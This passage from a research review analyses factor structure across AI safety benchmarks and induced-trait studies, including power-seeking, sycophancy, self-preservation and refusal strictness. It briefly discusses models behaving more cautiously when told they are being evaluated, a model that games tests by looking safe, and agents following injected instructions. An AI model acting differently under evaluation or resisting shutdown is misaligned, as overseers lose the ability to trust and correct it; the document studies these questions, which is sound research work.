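The scoring methods are another reason to doubt the third factor. AdvBench tests the same thing as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, but it loaded on a factor with Health-ORSC, the only other benchmark scored by string matching. A model that refuses in unusual words could lose points on both, which would make them correlate even if they measured different things. All three factors line up with the scoring methods, because language models judge all four benchmarks on the first factor and none of the others. Rescoring AdvBench with a language model would be a simple test. If AdvBench then loaded on the refusal strictness factor, the contextual harm factor would be mostly a product of the scoring.

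The benchmarks also group less neatly than the factor names suggest. AHB and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.56, although the refusal strictness and truthfulness factors are almost unrelated. AHB must therefore have a negative link with truthfulness that is separate from refusal strictness.

### A factor with two poles

All eight benchmarks give high scores for behavior their designers consider good, but they don't all correlate positively. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other, but their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are between −0.67 and −0.77. The factor behind them is bipolar, ranging from AI models that refuse almost anything that looks dangerous to models that answer almost anything.

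Averaging tests from both ends makes the scores partly cancel out. The mean correlation among these three benchmarks is −0.18 as scored and 0.78 after reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so alpha rises from below zero to 0.91. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used 25 well-chosen items to try to reproduce the ranking of AI models on the three-benchmark average. The reproduced and actual rankings correlated at 0.79 with the original scoring and at 0.96 after the reversal.

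Omega-hierarchical drops for the same reason, as in the earlier example where the sabotage tests had negative loadings. The direction of scoring doesn't affect the number of factors, because reversing a test's scoring changes the signs of its correlations but not the eigenvalues.

Reversing the scores is fine for measuring how strict a model is. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reasonably builds its scale scores by aligning items with the signs of their loadings and then averaging them. But reversal would hide evidence against the claim that some AI models have a stronger goal of acting well. Models with a stronger goal of this kind should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so OR-Bench-Hard should load positively. Its large negative loading contradicts the claim and fits a general caution much better. Another benchmark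 of harmful requests could not have distinguished the two explanations, because both predict that a model will refuse them.

Caution can also be a response to testing. In a separate experiment, the researchers told AI models that they were under evaluation and should be as careful as possible. When models followed this instruction on every item, their estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69 units, and a check for improbable response patterns flagged only 35% of the runs. Comparing the models with their earlier results flagged 84%. A factor analysis has no earlier results to compare with, so these models would appear strict. An AI model with the goal of looking safe during tests could get a high score on a general factor in the same way.

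### Would a second-order factor be general?

After the oblique rotation, refusal strictness correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm and at 0.01 with truthfulness. In a higher-order model, each of these correlations is the product of two loadings on the general factor:

1. No loading can exceed 1, so refusal strictness must load at least 0.65 to produce the correlation of 0.65.
2. Truthfulness can then load at most 0.01 / 0.65 = 0.015.
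3. The general factor therefore accounts for at most 0.02% of the variance in truthfulness.

The remaining correlation, between truthfulness and contextual harm, can't restore support for a general factor. If it were higher than 0.015, no higher-order model could reproduce all three correlations exactly.

Omega-hierarchical could still be fairly high even though the general factor has almost nothing to do with two of the eight benchmarks. Suppose every benchmark loads 0.80 on its own factor, the analyst reverse-scores OR-Bench-Hard, and refusal strictness and contextual harm each load √0.65 = 0.81 on the general factor. Omega-hierarchical is then 0.60 and ECV is 0.49. The problem would be obvious from the general loadings, which would be about 0.64 for six benchmarks and close to zero for TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer.

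### Inducing one trait at a time

Hunter and colleagues studied variants of the same AI model instead of models from different companies. They tried to raise one trait at a time, such as power-seeking or agreeableness, and measured how the other traits changed. They did this in four ways:

- instructing the model to show the trait
- giving it eight examples of the trait
- fine-tuning it on 50 examples
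- training it by reinforcement learning, with a judge's score for the trait as the reward

A language model scored every response from 0 to 100 for each trait. The three starting models were Qwen3.5-9B, the same model before post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant), and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. After dropping attempts that did not change the intended trait, the researchers had 89, 75 and 73 variants, respectively.

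Developers' differing safety efforts cannot produce correlations among variants of one model. The factors describe which traits move together when someone changes one of them, and this is closer to what the goal hypothesis is about than a comparison of finished products. The traits fell into three groups, with these average loadings:

- **Self-importance and risk:** narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), risk affinity (0.83), power-seeking (0.81), sycophancy (0.73), claiming sentience (0.54) and resource acquisition (0.51)
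- **Care:** agreeableness (0.88), caring about the user (0.83), punitiveness (−0.68), caring about animals (0.59), virtue ethics (0.50), spitefulness (−0.44) and neuroticism (−0.43)
- **Honesty and rules:** honesty and humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78) and rule-based ethics (0.75)

The factors were very similar in all three starting models. Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of loadings are proportional, was at least 0.92 between each factor and the corresponding factor in the other two models. The 95th percentile for random data was 0.58.

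That is good evidence that the factors didn't arise by chance, but the three replications are not fully independent. One of the models is an earlier stage of another, and all three learned from the same examples. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that examples of one trait usually contain hints of others. If the examples of narcissism also sounded power-seeking, all three models would have learned the two traits together. The number of factors is also less certain. Parallel analysis supported three for both Qwen models and four for Nemotron. When the researchers used only the 14 to 18 variants per model that were fine-tuned to raise a trait, it supported only one or two.

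Two steps in the study could have hidden a general factor. First, the researchers removed and replaced test questions whose sample answers also differed on several unintended traits. This prevents overlapping questions from creating correlations, but it could also remove the questions that would show a broad goal most clearly.

Second, before the factor analysis, they subtracted the average change that each method had produced. The three factors therefore leave out any shift shared across traits, such as a rise in power-seeking that occurred whichever trait a model was fine-tuned on. Shared shifts were substantial, since the average change from fine-tuning on other traits correlated at 0.58 with the change from fine-tuning on a particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average fine-tuned variant claimed sentience more often, cared less about the user and complied with more harmful requests. These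 changes mostly moved the model back toward its state before post-training, with a correlation of 0.88 across traits, so loss of post-training is a more likely explanation than a new goal.

### What varimax does to a general factor

Hunter and colleagues used varimax, an orthogonal rotation, so their factors are uncorrelated by construction. *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (2025) notes that varimax is often the default in statistical software and sometimes the only orthogonal option. Varimax maximizes the variance of the squared loadings on each factor, which favors factors with a few large loadings and many small ones. A general factor has similar loadings on every test, so its squared loadings vary little, and varimax rotates away from it.

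Two of the many ways to position three uncorrelated factors in the invented nine-test battery show the effect:

| Position | Loadings | Sum of the variances that varimax maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| Varimax | Each test loads 0.74 on its own group's factor and 0.21 on each of the other two | 0.170 |
| General factor first | Every test loads 0.67 on the first factor, and two smaller factors separate the groups | 0.009 |

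Both positions reproduce the correlations exactly. A reader who saw only the varimax loadings would probably conclude that honesty, corrigibility and sabotage are separate dispositions with minor overlap.

Very high varimax loadings don't rule out a general factor either. The loading of 0.92 for honesty and humility leaves 15% of that trait's variance unexplained by its main factor. If the other two factors explained all of that remainder equally, the trait would load 0.28 on each. If every test in a battery had this pattern, the group factors would correlate at 0.59, which is higher than the 0.5625 in the invented battery. The 0.59 is an upper limit because real scores always contain some unique variance.

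A different orthogonal rotation could have given a different result. According to *Temporal Functional Factor Analysis of Brain Connectivity* (2025), varimax simplifies the columns of the loading table, while the older quartimax method simplifies the rows. Quartimax therefore favors solutions in which each test has one large loading, and those loadings can all be on the same factor. If the group factors in the invented battery correlated at 0.80, quartimax would produce a general factor, while varimax would still spread it over three factors.

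*Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) shows that although all rotations fit equally well, varimax can identify the correct one when the factors are sparse. A general factor is not sparse, because every test loads on it. Varimax is therefore a reasonable choice for a researcher who already has grounds to believe that there is no general factor.

An oblique rotation of the same data would give the correlations among the three factors. If they were all near zero, there would be no general factor. If care correlated positively with honesty, and both correlated negatively with self-importance, a general factor running from good to bad behavior would be possible. A bifactor rotation of four factors would estimate each trait's loading on the general factor, from which one could calculate omega-hierarchical and ECV. Hunter and colleagues have released their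 data and code, so either analysis would be easy to run.

Some of their other results suggest that a factor of this kind would be weak. Fine-tuning a model to cooperate made it less agreeable and less caring toward the user, by about half a standardized unit each, and more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84. A general disposition to behave well would have moved all of these the other way. Effects were also often one-sided. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. If both kinds of training acted on one shared goal, each should affect the other trait. With fine-tuning, the effect of one trait on another had a correlation of only 0.18 with the reverse effect. With reinforcement learning the correlation was 0.56, so the case against a shared disposition is weaker there.

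### Self-preservation stands apart again

The largest average loading for self-preservation was −0.07, so on these averages the three factors together account for at most about 1.5% of its variance. Unlike the other results, this one does not depend on varimax, because rotation moves a test's variance between factors without changing the total. No rotation of these factors could therefore give self-preservation a large general loading. However, the loadings are averages over the three starting models, so larger loadings with opposite signs could have canceled out.

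Petrova and Burden also found a loading near zero, although their scores ran in the opposite direction. This result counts against the hypothesis that AI models differ in how strongly they protect their own influence. Power-seeking and resource acquisition load on the same factor, as the hypothesis predicts, but self-preservation should load on it too.

Self-preservation responds to training, but it doesn't change together with the other traits. Training a model to claim sentience raised it by 1.10, and training a model in rule-based ethics raised it by 0.57. Training for harmless traits raised self-preservation more often than any other concerning trait.

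### An audit that found no factor

Wang and colleagues analyzed five scores for 18 AI models. Two scores came from knowledge tests and three from safety benchmarks for agents, AI systems that act by using software tools. In R-Judge, a model judges whether an agent's recorded actions were safe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks.

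The result depended on the type of correlation. With ordinary correlations, the first component explained 48.7% of the variance and had an eigenvalue of 2.44, above the threshold of 2.18 from random data. With rank correlations, which reduce the influence of extreme scores by using only the order of the AI models, it explained 40.8% and had an eigenvalue of 2.04, too low for parallel analysis to retain it. The decision not to claim a factor therefore seems right, but with 18 models, the study can't rule one out either.

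Even the component the researchers describe is not a safety factor, because knowledge, R-Judge and InjecAgent load on it in one direction and AgentHarm loads in the other. AgentHarm's scoring probably contributes, because an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails gets credit for safety. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least knowledgeable models, had the highest AgentHarm score, 0.89. When the researchers left out the models from Meta, Llama's developer, AgentHarm no longer loaded in the opposite direction.

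R-Judge has the same two poles as the refusal benchmarks, since a model can do well at recognizing safe actions or at flagging unsafe ones. A model that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 on F1, the benchmark's headline measure, which is higher than five of the 21 models with usable results. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found that the tendency to avoid blackmail and leaks correlated at 0.41 with recognizing safe actions and at −0.46 with flagging unsafe ones. Neither correlation is statistically significant, but they show how the choice of metric could change the sign of a loading.

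### Why the batteries disagree

| Battery | Respondents | Method | Factors retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 behaviors under pressure | 24 AI models | Principal components, no rotation | 1 |
| Eight safety benchmarks | 134 AI models | Factor analysis, oblique rotation | 3, of which 2 are firm |
| 19 induced traits | 73 to 89 variants of each of three models | Factor analysis, varimax | 3 |
| Three agent-safety and two knowledge tests | 18 AI models | Principal components of rank correlations | 0 |

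The results of Petrova and Burden and of Hunter and colleagues could differ partly because the same correlations can be described in different ways. In the invented nine-test battery, the first principal component explains 49% of the variance and the next two explain 13% each. A researcher with few respondents would keep one component and report a dominant dimension. After a varimax rotation, the same correlations give three factors that each explain 21%.

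In the analysis of the eight benchmarks, the factors were free to correlate, but truthfulness still had almost no relation to refusal strictness, so rotation can't explain that result. The choice of tests is a more likely reason. The mean correlation was 0.57 among five harm benchmarks, close to the 0.54 for the 37 behaviors, but 0.10 among all eight benchmarks as scored. If Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had tested only responses to harmful requests, they might have reported a strong general safety factor.

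*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found a single dimension in an even narrower battery and takes it as evidence that AI models refuse different kinds of harmful requests through a shared mechanism. The correlations alone don't support this, because training against each kind of harm separately could also produce them, but the paper also cites supporting research on models' internal workings.

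The direction of scoring doesn't change the number of factors, but it affects how general a factor looks. Petrova and Burden scored their behaviors so that higher meant better, and nearly all the correlations were positive. This supports their case, because the same kind of scoring gave large negative correlations among the safety benchmarks. The support would be stronger if their battery included a trade-off as sharp as the one between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

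The respondents also differ. The 134 models range from about one billion parameters to about a trillion and come from dozens of developers, so one company's safety training influences the correlations less than it does among 24 models. The models are not all independent, since the full roster of 192 included 36 Qwen models and 19 from Mistral. A factor found among variants of one model has to be interpreted differently, because it can't reflect a disposition that all the variants inherit unchanged from the starting model.

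None of these studies fitted a bifactor model, and no one appears to have published a bifactor analysis of a battery of AI propensities. *AI Cartography* (2026) specifies a bifactor model for capability benchmarks, with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark, but describes the structure as untested for AI models. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports the closest published coefficient, an omega-hierarchical of 0.61, along with an alpha of 0.83. In that study, people rated how sycophantic chatbots seemed, so the general factor describes correlations among the raters' impressions, not among the behaviors of AI models.

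## Questionnaires answered by language models: high coefficients from models that do not fit

Researchers have also calculated omega-hierarchical from questionnaires in which an AI model rates statements about itself. The scores reflect how the model describes itself, which may differ from how it behaves. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 60-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. Each trait has three facets of four items.

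Without further instructions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most items every time, so there were no differences to analyze. The researchers therefore had each model answer as 100 personas, such as a vegan who practices yoga daily and works in marketing. They analyzed each model separately, so the respondents are the personas. A general factor would therefore describe how the personas differ, and would not reflect a goal that GPT-4 pursues equally in all of them.

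The table gives averages over the five traits when the AI model answered all the items in one conversation. The human values come from earlier studies.

| Respondents | Alpha | Omega-hierarchical | CFI of one-factor model | RMSEA of one-factor model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 personas | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 personas | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 personas | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
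| Humans | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.13 |

Every omega-hierarchical value passes the usual benchmark of 0.70, but no fitted model comes near the study's standards for acceptable fit (a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06). Llama 2 has the highest coefficient and the worst fit. When the AI models answered each item in a new conversation, omega-hierarchical was between 0.70 and 0.90, and CFI was lower for all three.

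The one-factor model fits GPT-4's personas about as poorly as it fits humans, so its poor fit alone does not show that GPT-4's answers have a different structure. Giving each facet its own factor raised CFI to 0.90 for humans and lowered it to 0.55 for GPT-4. However, the facet model that Sühr and colleagues fitted to the AI answers did not allow the facets to correlate, so it would fit badly if they were closely related. An analysis of all 60 items together provides better evidence. In human data, each trait's items load mainly on their own component, but none of the three AI models showed this pattern.

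### How a coefficient can be high when the model is wrong

Omega-hierarchical can be calculated from a model's loadings even if those loadings do not reproduce the correlations between items. Sühr and colleagues took the loadings from one-factor models. A one-factor model has no group factors, so everything the items share counts as general, and omega-hierarchical equals omega-total.

The invented nine-test battery shows the effect. Its tests correlate at 0.64 within groups and 0.36 between groups, and its true omega-hierarchical is 0.73. Suppose an analyst fits one factor to all nine tests:

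1. The best loadings are 0.66 for every test, so the model predicts a correlation of 0.43 for every pair.
2. This is 0.21 too low for the nine pairs within groups and 0.07 too high for the 27 pairs between groups. In a large sample, CFI would be about 0.70 and RMSEA about 0.22.
3. The errors cancel in the total score, because 9 × 0.21 equals 27 × 0.07. The model therefore reproduces the total score's variance of 39.96 exactly.
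4. Omega-hierarchical comes out as 81 × 0.43 / 39.96 = 0.87.

The coefficient is too high because the model is wrong, and only the poor fit reveals the problem. Sühr and colleagues conclude that neither alpha nor omega-hierarchical is meaningful when confirmatory factor analysis fails. The warning is sound, but discarding every coefficient from a model that misses the conventional fit limits would be too strict, since one-factor models of human answers miss them too. Examining where the model fails is more useful. Here the model underestimates only correlations within groups, so it needs group factors, and the corrected model gives a coefficient of 0.73.

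### How agreeing with everything creates a general factor

Questionnaires usually include reverse-worded items, such as "I am introverted" on a scale for extraversion. Before adding up the answers, researchers reverse the scores on these items, so that 5 becomes 1. Sühr and colleagues used reverse-worded items to measure agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. They subtracted the average score on these items, after reversal, from the average on the others. Someone who strongly agrees with everything scores 5 − 1 = 4.

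The average bias was close to zero among more than a million people who had taken a 50-item questionnaire online. It was 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and 0.6 for GPT-4, which was higher than the bias of 89% of the people.

These figures describe the level of agreement, but a factor arises only if some respondents agree more than others. Suppose ten items share only a tendency to agree, on which each loads 0.60, and five of them are reverse-worded. Before those five are reverse-scored, every pair of items correlates at 0.36, a one-factor model fits perfectly, and omega-hierarchical is 36 / 42.4 = 0.85. Reverse-scoring the five items changes their loadings to −0.60. The model still fits perfectly, but the loadings now sum to zero, so omega-hierarchical is also zero.

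With a real trait, the two kinds of item instead correlate negatively before reversal and positively after it. If both influences are present, an analyst can estimate the size of each. With loadings of 0.60 on the trait and 0.40 on agreement, two items worded in the same direction correlate at 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. After reversal, two items worded in opposite directions correlate at 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. Half the difference between these correlations, 0.16, is due to agreement. If every item were worded in the same direction, all the correlations would be 0.52, and the analyst could not tell how much was due to the trait.

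*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* also used an older Big Five questionnaire and reports an extreme case. Alpha for extraversion was 0.93 on the items worded in the direction of the trait, but only 0.17 on the full scale. The items worded in the opposite direction, once reverse-scored, almost certainly correlated negatively with the others. This would mean that AI models that agreed more with the items describing an extravert also tended to agree more with the items describing an introvert.

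The developers of the 60-item questionnaire account for agreement with a bifactor model, in which all 12 items of a trait load on a general factor that represents agreement and is uncorrelated with the three facets. If the analyst leaves the loadings free, only their signs in the original scoring distinguish agreement from extraversion. Sühr and colleagues also tried this model, but the software found no solution for any of the AI models.

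### Thirty-seven AI models as simulated employees

Agreement bias appears to be a smaller problem in newer AI models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared 37 AI models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 items. The items came from four questionnaires, on attitudes toward change, engagement with change, work engagement and work performance. Each AI model answered as 100 of the real employees, under five conditions:

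- no information about the employee
- gender and age
- gender, age, role and education
- a full profile of 11 facts, including how personally relevant the employee found recent changes at work
- the full profile and a description of those changes

The main results use the full profile, with all the items in one request. Each respondent is a simulated employee, so the factors describe differences among the simulated employees that one AI model produced.

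On all four questionnaires, the average ECV for the 37 AI models was 0.08 to 0.12 higher than the ECV for the real employees. For attitudes toward change, it was 0.76 for the AI models and 0.67 for the employees. For work performance, it was 0.58 and 0.45. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė interpret this as a shift toward a single evaluative axis, in which AI models merge qualities that people distinguish.

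Omega-hierarchical rose by 0.09 for work performance but barely changed on the other three questionnaires, where it was already close to 1 for the real employees. Values that high are hard to reconcile with the ECV. With three equal groups and equal loadings, an ECV of 0.67 limits omega-hierarchical to 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.33/3) = 0.86, however many items there are. The general factor may have been the first unrotated factor; the remaining factors would then have both positive and negative loadings, which largely cancel in the total score. ECV is therefore the more informative coefficient here.

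The researchers also could not test the fit of the model behind these coefficients, because their confirmatory factor analyses did not converge reliably. They added the bifactor analysis after settling their original plan. Because they used the same method for AI models and people, the difference in ECV is more credible than either value alone, but it does not show that a bifactor model describes either group.

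Agreement bias probably doesn't explain the higher ECV. The AI models' tendency to agree averaged only 0.24 human standard deviations above the employees'. In a smaller panel with repeated answers, ordinary and reverse-worded items correlated negatively before reverse-scoring for all 31 AI models, as they should. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest instead that an AI model turns a profile into one overall impression, such as "hardworking", or keeps choosing the same answer option for similar items. They did not test either explanation.

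The item "I don't like changes" shows how a profile could create a general factor. The AI models' answers to it correlated at −0.72 on average with the profile's rating of how relevant the changes were to the employee. Among the real employees, this correlation was −0.14. The AI models' answers correlated at only 0.05 on average with the same employees' own answers. If one fact in the prompt influences many answers this strongly, the answers will correlate, and the resulting factor will mostly reflect that fact.

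Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that AI models reproduce the direction of many relationships in human data, but that their answers are too consistent and vary too little to replace a survey. On an overall similarity score, the best AI model reached 0.81, while the real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.89. A Gaussian copula, a statistical generator that imitates the distribution of each item and the correlations between items, scored 0.82 after the researchers fitted it to data from the other 163 employees. The copula has no traits or goals, but its output would show a general factor whenever the correlations it imitated contained one.

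### A questionnaire written for language models

Questionnaires written for humans may contain the wrong questions for AI models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tested this with 300 new items about behavior such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 AI models answered every item 30 times, and the analysis weighted these repeated runs so that each model counted as one respondent.

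The factor analysis used 240 of the items and kept 100, in five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Alpha was at least 0.93 for each factor. But CFI was only 0.53 when each item could load on only one factor, and 0.65 when items could load on several. RMSEA was closer to the usual limit, at 0.079 and 0.072. The number of items may partly explain the low CFI, since keeping only the six best per factor raised it to 0.81.

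The study relies on replication instead of fit. The factors from the first 15 runs closely matched those from the last 15, and most of them also reappeared when the analysis left out one developer at a time. The main exception was verbosity, whose congruence with the original factor fell to 0.61 without OpenAI's four AI models.

The study did not fit a bifactor model, but the correlations among its five factors suggest that a general factor would be weak. None exceeds 0.38 in absolute value. When boldness is reversed, all ten correlations are positive and average 0.17, so a general factor would account for only about a sixth of the variance in the five factors.

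To compare self-descriptions with behavior, the researcher collected 2,500 responses to 20 ordinary user prompts. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the responses on the five factors, and three AI judges rated all 2,500. The table shows correlations across the 25 AI models.

| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
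| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and AI judges mostly agreed about how the AI models behaved, but the AI models' self-descriptions had little relation to the human ratings. Guardedness is the clearest case because people rated it most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it far more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, although its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The study used only 20 prompts and 25 AI models, so moderate relationships for single factors remain possible.

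Self-reported responsiveness matched the AI judges' ratings much better than the human raters' ratings. The difference was only just statistically significant, without correction for multiple tests. If it holds up, agreement between a questionnaire and an AI judge would be weak evidence that a factor describes behavior. Two types of question about the same tendencies also gave unrelated results. The AI models' scores from choosing between four possible responses to a scenario had an average correlation of −0.07 with their ratings of statements.

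### What fit can rule out

A researcher who finds a high omega-hierarchical in a battery about goals should check the fit of the factor model before interpreting the coefficient. But good fit doesn't validate the factor. The ten agreement items fit a one-factor model perfectly, yet their general factor has nothing to do with their content.

Behavioral tests need an equivalent of reverse-worded items. To check whether giving in to insistent users explains Petrova and Burden's results, a researcher could add scenarios in which the user pushes for the better response rather than the worse one, for example by insisting that the AI model admit an error it would otherwise hide. AI models that merely give in should do badly on the original scenarios and well on the new ones, while AI models with a strong goal of behaving well should do well on both.
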